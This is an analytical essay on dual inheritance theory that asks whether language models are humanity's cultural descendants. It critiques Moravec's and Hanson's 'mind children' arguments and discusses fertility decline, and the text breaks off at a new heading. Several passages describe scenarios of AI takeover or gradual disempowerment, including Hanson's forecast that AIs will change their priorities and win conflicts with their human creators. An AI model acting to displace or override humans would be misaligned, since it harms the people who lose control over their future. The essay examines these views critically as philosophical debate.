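# Are language models the cultural descendants of humanity? Dual inheritance theory and machines trained on human culture

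## Genes, culture and language models: the background

Dual inheritance theory explains human evolution through two kinds of inheritance, genetic and cultural. People get their genes from their two parents, and their languages, skills, beliefs and customs from anyone they learn from. Culture also changes over generations, though by its own rules. A language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, mostly by people, so it acquires much of what humans pass on by learning but none of their genes.

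The first question is whether a language model is a cultural descendant of humanity. The second is whether cultural descent alone would be enough for humanity to continue if no more children were born. Experiments on how models learn bear directly on the first question. The second also depends on how humanity is defined, and people who agree on every fact about the models can still disagree about that.

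### Culture as a second inheritance

Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues (2024), in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*, trace the theory to the mathematical work of two Stanford geneticists, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who were reacting to public claims that genes determine intelligence. In 1973 the pair published two models. In the first, children take a trait partly from a parent and partly from the group around them, and the trait's average and spread depend on the balance between those influences. In the second, genes and parental teaching affect the same trait, and Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman calculated how alike relatives would be. Because parents' teaching can also make children resemble them, family resemblance alone does not show that genes are responsible. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson, who began publishing their own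 models in 1978, added a psychology of the learner.

In *Culture Is Essential*, the opening pages of their 2005 book *Not By Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd define culture as information that can affect what individuals do and that they acquire from other members of their species through teaching, imitation and other social means. This definition is narrow in a way that matters for machines. They use "information" to mean mental states, conscious or not, such as ideas, values, skills and attitudes. Knowing how to make a pot is therefore culture, but the pot itself is not.

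The species clause is harmless in a book about people, but it rules out a language model having culture from humans, whatever the evidence, because a program belongs to no species. The reference to mental states would also raise the dispute over whether programs have any. Mesoudi (2024), in the encyclopedia article *Cultural Evolution*, uses a looser definition that covers anything one individual learns socially from another, and he counts books and the internet among the sources. A definition along his lines, that culture is information that affects behaviour and that its holder acquired from others by social learning, leaves open whether a model can have culture from humans.

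Richerson and Boyd use bitter plants to show why we should speak of cultural inheritance rather than just say that people learn from their surroundings. Many plants contain poisons, and natural selection has made those poisons taste bitter to the animals that might eat them. An animal that tastes such a plant and leaves it alone has learned for itself, and what it learned is lost when it dies. Willow bark is bitter too, but somebody long ago found that it works as a medicine, and the belief spread until whole populations took it, although their sense of taste hadn't changed. To explain why they take it, one has to follow the belief from person to person and ask why it spread, much as a biologist asks why a gene did.

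The parallel with genes is deliberately loose. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* points out that the theory's founders do not claim that cultural transmission works like the copying of DNA. Cultural traits may blend, as when a child who grows up between two accents ends up with one in the middle, which no gene for an accent could produce by itself.

### Who learns from whom

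Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman classified learning by the relation between teacher and learner. Vertical transmission is learning from parents, oblique transmission is learning from other members of the older generation, and horizontal transmission is learning from peers. Human genes pass only from parent to child, but culture passes in all three ways. Mesoudi notes that horizontal transmission changes a culture faster than vertical transmission does. How much each type contributes varies with the society and the trait. In 1986 the anthropologist Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza published a field study of how Aka foragers in the Central African Republic learn practical skills. They estimated that parents played a large part in this learning. According to Fogarty and colleagues, later studies replicated and refined the result.

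Learners copy selectively. A transmission bias is a systematic tendency to prefer some content or teachers over others, or to change what one passes on. "Bias" is a neutral term here. People pick up information about social relationships, or anything that stirs their emotions, more readily than other information. They also copy people who are prestigious, successful or similar to themselves. *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* defines conformity as copying the majority more than in proportion to its size. If 70 per cent of a village sows in March, a conformist newcomer will sow in March with a probability above 70 per cent.

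Small habits like these have large effects on a population. Conformity can keep neighbouring groups different for generations, because each new learner copies the local majority. A preference for prestigious teachers can start an escalating competition to display prestige, and Mesoudi compares the enormous mansions that result with peacocks' tails.

Humans evolved to copy one another a great deal. Richerson and Boyd argue that a lot of imitation mixed with a little individual learning does better than either extreme, even in many environments that change fast. A population that only copied would keep doing the wrong thing after the climate changed, while one in which everyone learned alone would be limited to what a person can learn in a single lifetime. With a mixture, a few lucky or clever people find an improvement, the rest copy it, and the next generation adds another, which researchers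 call cumulative culture. Many animals have traditions, but on Mesoudi's reading of the evidence, only humans unambiguously have traditions that keep improving.

### Milk

Genes and culture also act on each other. Evolved tastes and habits of mind affect what people learn and pass on, and customs affect which genes do better than others. *Not by Selection Alone* (Kasser, Lala and colleagues, 2025) treats this feedback as the core of the theory. The standard example is lactase persistence.

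Infants digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with the enzyme lactase. In most people, as in other mammals, production of the enzyme falls during childhood, and adults who drink milk may suffer anything from cramps to severe diarrhoea. Within the last 10,000 years, some populations evolved lactase persistence, in which the lactase gene stays active into adulthood. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports the trait in roughly a third of present-day populations. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that the main European variant and one of the African variants arose independently, and that each is a change to a single letter of DNA near the lactase gene.

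On the usual account, herding came first. People domesticated animals, learned to milk them and taught their children to do the same. Milk then provided calories, water and calcium to adults who could digest it. Those adults left more children, so the genetic variant that let them digest milk spread. A custom passed on by teaching had thus changed which genes became common. The spread of the variant in turn made dairying more worthwhile, because more adults could drink milk.

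The details are less settled than the textbook version. Evershed and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, mapped 9,000 years of milk use from about 7,000 fat residues in pottery from more than 550 archaeological sites. Europeans used milk widely from the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, onwards. But when the team compared statistical models, the extent of milk use explained selection for lactase persistence less well than did the rise and fall of populations, the density of settlement and the use of wild animals, which the researchers treated as signs of famine and disease. The University of Bristol's *Famine and disease drove the evolution of lactose tolerance in Europe* explains that in a famine, people without the variant would have been more likely to die before or during their reproductive years. Kasser and colleagues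 add that some populations may have fermented milk into yogurt, which contains less lactose, instead of evolving the ability to digest milk as adults. Dairying still matters in these accounts, because the variant is useful only to adults who drink milk.

Human biology also shapes customs. In many cultures doorways are slightly above head height, which Richerson and Boyd attribute to the many pain sensors in the human skull. Researchers disagree about how far culture can depart from what genes favour. Either way, a learner that has no genes but learns from people is learning from creatures whose tastes and fears evolved.

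### Cultural ancestors and the Price equation

A person has the same two genetic parents for eye colour as for blood group. In *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, Claire El Mouden and colleagues (2014) defined a cultural counterpart to genetic ancestry. If A's version of a trait influenced B's, A is B's cultural ancestor for that trait and B is A's cultural descendant.

The words "for that trait" matter most, because someone can have different cultural ancestors for different traits. If a woman learned harmony from a church organist and sauces from an aunt, the organist is her ancestor in music but not in cooking. If her grandson teaches her to send photographs by phone, he is her cultural ancestor for that skill. The definition does not require kinship, a shared species or a large influence. A parrot that has picked up its owner's greeting is the owner's cultural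 descendant for that greeting. A language model is therefore very likely to be a cultural descendant of some people for some trait. It is harder to say which traits, from which people, and how strong the influence was.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 helps to keep track of such influence. El Mouden and colleagues adapted it to culture, and one of them, Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, explains it with singers who learn their songs from one another. Take a set of cultural ancestors and a set of descendants. Write z for an ancestor's value on some trait. Write c for the ancestor's cultural fitness, meaning how much influence that person's version has on the versions later learners hold, on a scale where the average is 1. Write Δz for the difference between what the learners end up with and what the ancestor had. Then:

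Δz̄ = cov(c, z) + E(cΔz)

The change in the average trait equals the covariance of cultural fitness with the trait, plus the average change made in transmission. E stands for an average, and the c inside it gives more weight to ancestors with more influence. The covariance measures selection, and it is positive when people with high values of the trait have more influence than others.

Each ancestor's value, altered by Δz, enters the next generation in proportion to c, so the new average is E(c(z + Δz)). Subtracting the old average, E(z), gives a change of E(cz) − E(z) + E(cΔz). When c averages 1, the first two terms equal the covariance of c and z.

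Suppose half a population scores 1 on some trait and the other half scores 0, so the average is 0.5. People who score 1 have a cultural fitness of 1.2, and people who score 0 have a cultural fitness of 0.8. If learners copied perfectly, the next average would be (1.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0) ÷ 2 = 0.6, so selection adds 0.10. But learners lower each value they copy by 0.05, so the average rises only to 0.55. If they lowered each value by 0.15, the average would fall to 0.45, even though the high scorers would still be the more influential teachers.

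Nettle shows how easily an observer could get this wrong. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner drawing on five singers from the previous generation, and measured how unpredictable the songs were. In the first run, learners preferred teachers with simple songs and copied them faithfully on average. In the second, they chose teachers at random but simplified the parts they forgot. In the third, they preferred teachers with elaborate songs but failed to reproduce the elaboration. The songs grew simpler along almost the same curve in all three runs, even though selection favoured simplicity in the first, was absent in the second and favoured complexity in the third.

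With genes the transmission term is usually close to zero, because DNA is copied in the same way whatever it encodes. People, by contrast, forget, tidy up and improve what they copy, and these changes run in consistent directions. A difference between human writing and a model's output could likewise come from whose writing the developers used or from how the model changes it in learning. The equation can separate those causes only if we already know who influenced whom and how much. It describes exactly a change that has already happened, but does not predict what will happen in the next generation.

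### How developers make a language model

Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train a network of adjustable numbers to predict the next word or piece of a word at each point in passages from a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly so that the pieces that really came next would have received a higher probability. After enough text, the network can continue almost any kind of writing, including kinds that are unsuitable for an assistant. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on examples of good answers. They also have it produce its own answers, which human raters, other models or automatic checks score, and adjust the network towards the answers that scored well. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, often larger, model, so it may get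 much of its human material second-hand.

Fitting numbers to text can count as social learning even though no teacher is present and no writer meant to teach a machine. A reader who learns to bake from a dead author's cookery book has learned socially on any ordinary view, and a child can pick up an accent without anyone intending it. We need evidence to determine what training on text passes on. Mesoudi also leaves open the larger question of whether artificial intelligence is a third form of evolution, alongside the genetic and the cultural.

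### Three senses of "descendant"

The word "descendant" can mean something that others caused, something that belongs to their lineage, or something with a claim to succeed them. People arguing about machines easily slip from one meaning to another.

Causation is the weakest of these. People cause everything they make, including bridges. Cultural ancestry is a stricter kind of causation, because the ancestor's version of a trait has to influence the descendant's version of the same trait. An engineer who designed the chips a model runs on helped to cause the model, but that doesn't make her its ancestor in grammar or humour.

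Belonging to the same line also requires inheritance. Nettle argues that a system involves inheritance only if influence runs one way and it is possible to say which ancestors influenced which descendants, and how strongly. Much of human culture fails this test. If two colleagues send a draft back and forth until both have changed their minds, they have influenced each other, and neither is the other's ancestor. The classic models avoid this problem by assuming that a trait passes to each person once in a lifetime. That assumption suits the sounds of a native language fairly well, but it suits moral and political opinions badly. Nettle also cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's point that something with too many parents has no parents at all.

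A language model meets the direction criterion well, at least in pretraining, because the text exists before the model does, though the direction becomes less clear once people learn from models and write the text for the next one. It meets the counting criterion badly because its training text has a vast number of writers. Nettle concludes that culture is a system of inheritance only as a metaphor or an idealisation. That weakens the case for cultural descent from people to models, but it also weakens the case for cultural descent from people to their pupils, so it is not a reason to treat the two differently.

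He also considers keeping the idea of a line of descent by treating songs, rather than singers, as its members. Each performance then descends from earlier performances, and the direction of descent is always clear. But people are no longer part of the line; they become the environment in which songs compete. If we treat writing the same way, texts that kept producing new texts through machines might form an unbroken line, but it would be a line of texts, and whether humanity had continued would still be an open question.

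A claim to succeed someone concerns entitlement, which is separate from causation and descent. A burglar who learned to open locks by watching a locksmith is the locksmith's cultural descendant in that skill, but he has no claim on the shop. The locksmith's adopted daughter may have a full claim on it even if she and the locksmith share no recent ancestor. No measure of cultural fitness could settle either case. The word "children", which some writers use for intelligent machines, combines all these meanings, because parents cause their children, share a lineage with them, and ordinarily leave them their property.

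## Moravec and Hanson: the argument that machines are humanity's children

The usual name for machine offspring, "mind children," comes from the 1988 book *Mind Children* by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He predicted that culture would one day pass from machine to machine without people, and he welcomed the prospect. The economist Robin Hanson later used the same phrase to argue that people who want to fight advanced AI because it is strange are turning against their own descendants. Moravec's prediction could come true without Hanson being right, because a prediction about where culture will be stored and who will maintain it doesn't establish how people should feel about the machines.

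### The genetic takeover

Moravec took his central idea from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, whose 1982 book *Genetic Takeover* is about the origin of life. DNA and RNA are so complicated that it is hard to see how they could have formed on a lifeless planet. Cairns-Smith suggested that tiny crystals of clay came first. A growing crystal repeats its own irregularities in each new layer, so when it breaks, the pieces carry the same pattern, which works as a crude gene. In his account, some patterns helped their crystals spread by promoting the formation of organic molecules. Eventually some of those molecules could copy themselves, and they replaced the clay because they were better at carrying heredity. According to Tyler's talk *Memetic Takeover*, which traces the idea from Cairns-Smith to Moravec, Cairns-Smith thought that life had gone through more than one such replacement.

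Moravec argued that another takeover had begun, with DNA being replaced as the clay had been. He made the argument in his book *Mind Children* and in *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (1989), a chapter in a volume on artificial life. In the book, he starts from the point that genes once determined almost everything about our ancestors, whereas people now also rely on a large stock of information in nervous systems, libraries and computers. That stock still depends completely on living people, but machines do more each year to maintain and extend it. Moravec expected machines to learn eventually to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves on their own, which would complete the takeover. Human DNA would then be "out of a job", and culture would evolve from one generation of machines to the next, free of the limits of human biology.

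Machines will have completed a takeover only when they no longer depend on people, and intelligence alone doesn't make them independent. A program that beats every chess grandmaster still needs people to build its computer, supply the electricity and care about chess. Tyler compares today's mixture of brains and computers to a horse and cart, half animal and half machine. Many ideas still spread only if a person agrees to pass them on, and he expects intelligent machines to remove that bottleneck.

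But a takeover is not obviously a kind of inheritance. In Cairns-Smith's story, the organic molecules took over the clay's function without copying its patterns, and started a line of their own. The typewriter in Tyler's example likewise displaced the pen, but its design came mostly from other machines. Moravec conflates takeover with inheritance when he writes of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Machines that kept human engineering but discarded the literature, law and jokes would meet his condition for a takeover just as well as machines that kept everything, but whether machines would be progeny in any interesting sense depends on what they kept.

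Moravec welcomes the change because of what is lost at death. A person's genes usually survive in children and other relatives, but most of what the person has learned does not, and he regards that as a disaster for the mental half of us. This is a better reason for preserving particular minds than for building new ones, because a machine that has read a whole library still doesn't preserve what a dead person knew and never wrote down.

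Six years after the book, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec gave a timetable. Robots would have the computing power of a reptile's brain in the 2000s, a mammal's in the 2010s, a primate's in the 2020s and a human's in the 2030s. They would learn first by conditioning, then by practising in simulation and watching others, and would reason fluently only at the last stage. Language models instead learned to use language from human writing, without first learning to get around a house. They therefore support his argument about culture better than the robots he imagined, which would have learned much of what they knew from physical experience.

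The same talk also shows that someone can call machines humanity's children without committing to treat them as children. Moravec supposed that by about 2050 people would live like pensioners on taxes paid by fully automated companies, and that robots would not be allowed to vote. He saw little reason for qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because designers could build a robot to enjoy it.

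### Hanson's argument, step by step

Hanson teaches at George Mason University and worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993. He published *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* in Quillette in 2023, after a petition had called for a six-month halt to some AI research and prominent researchers had compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Part of his answer is a forecast. Progress in software has been gradual, companies watch and test their systems closely, and so he sees no concrete reason to expect an AI that is suddenly able and inclined to kill everyone. The argument from descent is a separate one, and he calls it his main point. It can be laid out like this:

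1. A person's "genes" are whatever parts of that person code for the behaviour of the person and the person's descendants.
2. For at least ten thousand years, most human "genes" in this sense have been in culture, not DNA.
3. People are now giving these cultural "genes" to AIs.
4. AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass them on.
5. So AIs are literally our descendants.
6. Natural selection generally favours instincts to favour one's descendants, even very different ones.
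7. So to fight AIs because they are strange is an evolutionary mistake.

The definition of "genes" in the first step is circular, because we have to know who someone's descendants are to identify their genes, and the argument then uses the genes to identify the descendants. Hanson proposes a fix in a blog post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, which starts from a general theory of Darwinian selection. Some things tend to cause similar things to exist later, with the same tendency, and such things spread wherever they can. Hanson counts the later things as descendants, whether the similarity is passed on through DNA or through culture.

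The new definition avoids circularity but is very broad. Hanson accepts that if you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are technically descendants. The copies of a computer virus also qualify, as do a novel and the later novels it influenced. He doesn't think this breadth refutes his view, because most such lines of descent share few features with us and soon end. He writes that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread under many different conditions.

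Given that ranking, calling AIs "literally" our descendants no longer helps Hanson, since the pebbles are literal descendants too. His argument now depends on where AIs rank, and one of the criteria is harm to other descendants. Someone who thinks advanced AI may kill everybody, including every child alive at the time, would therefore put AI near the bottom of Hanson's own list. Hanson can answer that AIs are unlikely to do this, but he and his opponents disagreed about that forecast in the first place.

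One reader of the post objected that biologists reserve "descendant" for biological offspring. The objection is weak, because El Mouden and colleagues, whose definition of cultural ancestry appeared in the previous section, reasonably use the word for cultural influence too. But they always specify a trait, and Hanson doesn't.

Hanson argues that most of our "genes" are cultural because cultural evolution now dominates DNA evolution. The claim is hard to assess, because nobody has said how to count these "genes". It is plausible that culture now drives most change, since people live very differently from their ancestors of ten thousand years ago and genes explain little of the difference. But culture can change more than genes without mattering more. Hunger, pain, attachment to infants and the capacity to learn a language are all old, and they still do much to determine what people do, including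 which customs they learn.

Hanson could answer that the foundations are beside the point because nobody is proud of hunger, and what people want to hand on is what they have built. That may be true of many people. It is a claim about what they value, though, and the premise was about what codes for their behaviour. (How far culture can actually pull away from genes is a separate question, on which falling birth rates provide some evidence.)

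For the third step, Hanson lists what people are passing to AIs: awe, laughter, love, friendship, art, music, markets, law, democracy, inquiry and liberty. The list is flattering, since human writing is also full of fraud, cruelty and contempt, and a model that learns from writing can learn those too. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he makes the stronger claim that AIs are inheriting almost everything in our culture that they are capable of inheriting. The qualification "that they are capable of inheriting" makes this claim nearly empty, because the same could be said of a parrot and its owner's culture.

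A stronger version of the claim is that a language model has acquired a far larger share of human culture than any parrot. It can explain a contract, write a passable sonnet and follow the etiquette of a condolence letter. But the list still mixes things that exist mainly in public practice, such as law and markets, with laughter and love, where many people would say that the expression is the lesser part. The third step is well supported for law, but for love it depends on a dispute about minds that no fact about inheritance will resolve.

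In the fourth step, Hanson claims only a tendency, and small losses compound. If each generation of AIs kept 95 per cent of some feature, about 60 per cent would be left after ten generations and 36 per cent after twenty. Hanson doesn't expect perfect fidelity anyway. He predicts in *AI is Acceleration* that AIs will change their priorities and win conflicts with their human ancestors, as he thinks descendants have always done. He points out that past generations made great sacrifices for heirs who later adopted values their elders disliked.

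That is a fair reply to anyone who demands more loyalty from machines than from grandchildren. But even a grandchild who rejects every family opinion is born with a human nervous system and human needs, which limit how far each generation is likely to stray. An AI has no such starting point unless its developers supply one.

### From inherited traits to children

Suppose all four steps hold, so that AIs have many human traits, acquired them from people and will pass them on. Does that make them our descendants without qualification?

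A child's genes all come from the same two parents, but a model's cultural ancestors differ from trait to trait. Its ancestors for legal prose are mostly lawyers, its ancestors for chess openings are people who wrote about chess, and its manner with customers may owe a lot to the people its developer paid to rate answers. Counting more traits would add to this long list of partial ancestors without making any of them a parent.

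Hanson's best reply would be to treat humanity as a single ancestor, so that every trait on the list comes from the same source and the model descends from humanity as a whole. This is the most defensible reading of his argument, but it doesn't let him tell each reader that AIs "will pass on your genes", and the instincts he appeals to concern a creature's own offspring. A herder whose stories nobody ever wrote down has almost no influence on any language model. He shares a good deal of culture with people who wrote, but that doesn't make him the model's ancestor, just as an aunt shares genes with her niece without being her ancestor. The model is at most something like a niece to him. Selection can favour helping nieces, so Hanson's argument keeps some force, but people don't usually put a niece's interests above those of their own children.

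Tim Tyler attacks the same step in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024). He writes that a human being has many independent lines of inheritance, each with its own generations. One runs through DNA and another through memes, Richard Dawkins's word for units of culture, so calling something a descendant is meaningless without saying on which line. AIs will inherit memes and, unless someone goes to considerable trouble, no DNA. If they replaced people, the memetic line would continue and the genetic line would end, and someone could object to losing the genetic line without being mistaken about the memetic one. Tyler does not dispute the prediction itself. In *Memetic Takeover* he expects engineered machines to replace the whole apparatus of evolved biology, perhaps quite soon. One can therefore accept Moravec's whole forecast and still reject Hanson's description of it.

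Hanson's argument also requires descendants and rivals to be separate groups, but one group can be both. Army officers who study the language, law and cooking of a country before invading it are its cultural descendants in all three respects and also its rivals.

Hanson deals with rivalry through an analogy with space travel. He imagines a proposal to keep everyone on Earth, because people in space would one day outnumber those who stayed behind and might even kill them. He thinks this is a mistake. As long as nobody lives in space, future space people are one kind of descendant among others, and evolution gives us no general reason to oppose one kind in favour of another. He adds in brackets that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be worse suited to space than other people's.

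When we apply the analogy to AI, the exception covers every parent. Unless we emulate human brains in computers, a possibility Hanson explores in *The Age of Em*, nobody's biological children can take part in the expansion into what he calls "mind-space". He can avoid this result by counting AIs among each reader's own descendants, but that is the conclusion he wanted the analogy to support.

### What selection favours and what people should want

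The sixth step generalises about instincts, which past selection has shaped. Parental love is common because parents who looked after their children left more grandchildren. No creature has yet left more offspring by being kind to a machine, so selection has had no opportunity to favour such kindness. Tyler adds that selection doesn't favour indulging descendants indiscriminately, and remarks that Hanson's classification would also count the gut bacteria people excrete as descendants. Hanson's ranking answers the point about bacteria, but not the lack of past selection for kindness to machines.

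Even with that history, the word "mistake" would need defending. Selection has no purposes, so someone who acts against what it favours is mistaken only if they wanted to spread their line. A couple who use contraception understand what they are doing. Two readers of Hanson's post made this point. One wrote that Hanson never explains why we should care about AI descendants, given that the instincts and traditions behind our concern for children are about human children. Another doubted that people value descendants as such, and said that they love particular people and care about humanity because of what its members have in common, such as the capacity for human experience.

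Hanson makes the modest reply that if somebody's hostility to AI comes only from an old fear of powerful strangers, it is reasonable to ask whether the fear fits the case, as one might ask about a fear of harmless spiders. This is a good answer to people whose only argument is a comparison between AI and an alien invasion, but it doesn't address a specific account of how an AI might come to kill people.

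A more ambitious reply is that values last only if someone or something continues to hold them. When a line of people or machines dies out, the values that only it held disappear too, so anyone who cares about the distant future has to take an interest in what will last. That seems right, but it gives people a reason to help their own values survive, not to adopt the values of whatever happens to survive.

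### Cultural drift

Much of Hanson's later writing returns to the worry about carriers, which he calls cultural drift. He argues in *AI is Acceleration* that most cultures used to be well adapted because there were many of them, they competed hard, they resisted change and their surroundings changed slowly. Then capitalism transformed technology and work, and people spent much of their new wealth on keeping capitalism out of the rest of life, including love, friendship, parenting and government. Hanson thinks those parts of culture now change quickly, with little selection against bad changes, and his clearest evidence is low fertility. Tyler disputes the term "drift", which in biology means change without selection. He thinks the ideas that lower fertility are spreading because selection favours them.

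In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson presents AI as a possible cure for cultural drift. He observes that people who would never let markets run their families seem readier to let markets run AIs, and that competition among AIs could be strong enough to produce well-adapted cultures again. This could fail if people love AIs so much that they protect them from the market, or fear them so much that they pass laws "slaving AI to human culture". In *The End Of Culture*, he suggests that drift might be fixed soon after AIs replace humans throughout the economy.

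These hopes fit badly with Hanson's 2023 essay, in which he presented AIs as heirs who would carry on love, friendship and democracy, among other things. He now thinks love, friendship and government are among the areas of culture that have gone wrong, and he wants competition to give AIs something better adapted. In terms of the Price equation, he once relied on the total change being small and now hopes it will be large. AIs would still be our descendants however much they changed, just as people are still descended from fish. But Hanson recommended AIs partly for what they have in common with us, and that will shrink the more his remedy succeeds.

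In return, he can argue by comparison that if human culture is going to decline anyway, we are no longer choosing between machine heirs with altered values and human heirs who keep ours. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* accepts part of this, granting that anyone who values truth-seeking, wealth or personal autonomy has some interest in preserving the civilisation that supports these things. The essay also suggests a less drastic remedy, in which truth-seeking might survive a dark age in something like monasteries, without a general return to harsh cultural selection.

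A reader of Hanson's post on AI and drift asked why anyone would want better-adapted AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to leave humans out. The same reader complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" for several different things, including a culture that spreads well, a culture whose members have many children, and an AI that earns money for its owner. These kinds of success can conflict, as in the reader's example of modern capitalism, which makes profits but lowers birth rates.

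Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop the worry into a general theory in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because these systems needed people to take part. As machines become more competitive than people, everyone who makes decisions comes under pressure to use fewer people, and those who refuse lose out to those who don't. The result would be very close to Moravec's completed takeover. Moravec also thought that culture has been tied to human beings because it depends on them, and that machines could end that dependence. He looked forward to this, whereas Kulveit and colleagues call it an existential catastrophe.

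Hanson also argues that ancestors could prevent their descendants from changing only by acquiring unprecedented powers over them. A commenter on the post *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* replied that nobody has to prevent change for ever. With perhaps a billion years ahead, people can spend more than the next ten working out how values drift before they allow much of it. The commenter admits that a delay could become permanent and stifle the future. But a generation that waits can still change its mind, which it may be unable to do after handing over control.

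### Who holds the view in 2026

Hanson still holds this view. One of the many posts about drift on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, is titled "Don't Other AIs" (25 September 2026). He has also appeared on Daniel Faggella's podcast series about "worthy successors" to humanity, in an episode called *A Successor Must be Adaptive*. Faggella asks his guests what should come after humans, and being descended from us isn't enough to make a successor worthy. In January 2026, he and the journalist Robert Wright discussed, among other things, whether a successor has to be sentient and which kinds of succession to avoid (NonZero Newsletter, 2026).

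Others use the language of family with more reservations. In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks there is a significant chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction. He adds that such an AI might be humanity, or much of what is worth preserving in it, and calls this possibility "our worthy descendants". He offers it as one reason to be less certain of doom, then discusses how developers could make such systems humble and cautious. The science-fiction writer David Brin addresses AIs directly as "New Kids" whose parents are making muddled plans for them. But in *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* (2026), he argues that the only route to a soft landing is to have AIs compete with one another under well-defined incentives, so that some of them protect us from predatory ones.

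Ginevra Davis opens *The Silicon Man*, a March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine, with a less flattering image of humanity's role. It comes from a 2014 tweet in which Elon Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, passing on almost none of its own features. The image therefore includes Moravec's idea that machines will take over from humans, but not his idea that they are humanity's children.

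One opponent, Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, describes the ideology behind the AI industry as an antihumanist project and compares it with twentieth-century eugenics. Torres opens with an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated at length. When pressed on whether it should survive, Thiel said yes, then wished for people who could transform their hearts, minds and bodies. His wish is to change human beings, which is little evidence that he wants machines to inherit from them.

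In *Handing over humanity* (November 2026), Ruxandra Teslo quotes a man at one of the large AI laboratories whose attitude is nearer to surrender. He expects a superintelligence to rule over everyone for good. He told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but that nobody could stop it now and he feared universal death more. Teslo found such thinking common in San Francisco after only three weeks there, but one anonymous remark and a newcomer's impression aren't enough to establish how common it is. The man would accept the machines' rule because he sees no way to avoid it, and nothing he told her suggests that he thinks of them as his children.

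## Falling birth rates: can culture run free of genes?

Moravec's and Hanson's arguments both depend on culture being able to evolve in ways that genes would not favor. Richerson and Boyd's main human example of this is the fall in birth rates. Over the past 200 years, people with very different religions, languages and economies have come to have about two children or fewer. Colleran (2016) calls this one of the most striking cultural convergences in history in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*. The change puzzles biologists because animals usually have more young when food is plentiful, but people in rich countries have fewer children than they could raise.

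Culture has at least some independence from genes if a habit can spread across continents while the people who adopt it leave fewer descendants. It is harder to say whether culture could become wholly independent, and the answer may be different for machines.

### How a norm that costs children can spread

Richerson and Boyd's explanation starts with competition for jobs. In a passage that Hanson quotes in his blog post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, they observe that modern economies need managers, politicians and other professionals, who earn well and have high status. Many people want these jobs, and those who delay marriage and children to spend longer on education and work have an advantage in getting them. Other people then pay more attention to them than to people in ordinary jobs, and imitate them more. The beliefs that helped these professionals succeed therefore spread, and since those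 beliefs usually lead to having fewer children, family size falls.

In this account, small families can spread without anyone recommending them. A teacher who had her only child at 38 may never mention it in class, but her pupils can see her career, and some of them will want one like it. Colleran points out that teachers pass on the value of education and are also examples of it. Most people can become parents, but a company has only one chief executive, and far more people see how the chief executive lives than see how any one parent does.

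Learners often can't tell which habits made a person successful, so copying the person's whole way of life can make sense. Richerson and Boyd describe an experiment in which people gave their opinions on student activism after hearing from an expert. They were as likely to adopt the opinion of an expert on the Ming dynasty as that of an expert on activism. For most of human history, imitating high-status people probably also helped imitators pass on their genes, because status and wealth usually went with having more surviving children.

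The explanation also requires people to learn from someone other than their parents. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman argued that Italian women picked up the habit of having few children from their peers and from other women of their mothers' generation. If daughters had learned only from their mothers, women who wanted large families would have raised more daughters who wanted the same, and the preference for small families would have died out.

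### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how much learning from non-parents this takes. Suppose half the adults hold a norm favouring small families and leave 0.8 surviving children each, while the other half leave 1.2. (One surviving child per adult would keep the population the same size.) Both parents in a couple hold the same norm. Each child copies a teacher's norm with probability t and otherwise copies its parents' norm. Ninety per cent of teachers hold the small-family norm, because it helped them become teachers.

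For every 100 adults, the 50 who hold the norm have 40 children and the other 50 have 60. So among children who copy their parents, only 40 per cent adopt the norm, whereas 90 per cent of those who copy a teacher do. Its share in the next generation is:

0.9t + 0.4(1 − t) = 0.4 + 0.5t

This is more than half if t is greater than 0.2. If t is 0.4, the norm's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and the new generation has 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.96 children per adult. If t and the mix of teachers stay the same, the share rises to 66 per cent a generation later and levels off at about 79 per cent. By then each adult has about 0.89 children, so the population shrinks by 11 per cent per generation.

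In the first step, holders of the norm make up half the population but have 60 per cent of the influence on the next generation. On the scale used in the Price equation, their cultural fitness is 1.2 and everyone else's is 0.8. The two groups' numbers of children are in the reverse ratio.

The norm spreads because the competition for teaching posts favours people who hold it. Learning from teachers isn't enough by itself. If only half the teachers held the norm, as in the population at large, its share would be 0.4 + 0.1t, which is less than half whenever t is below 1.

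### The evidence, and other explanations

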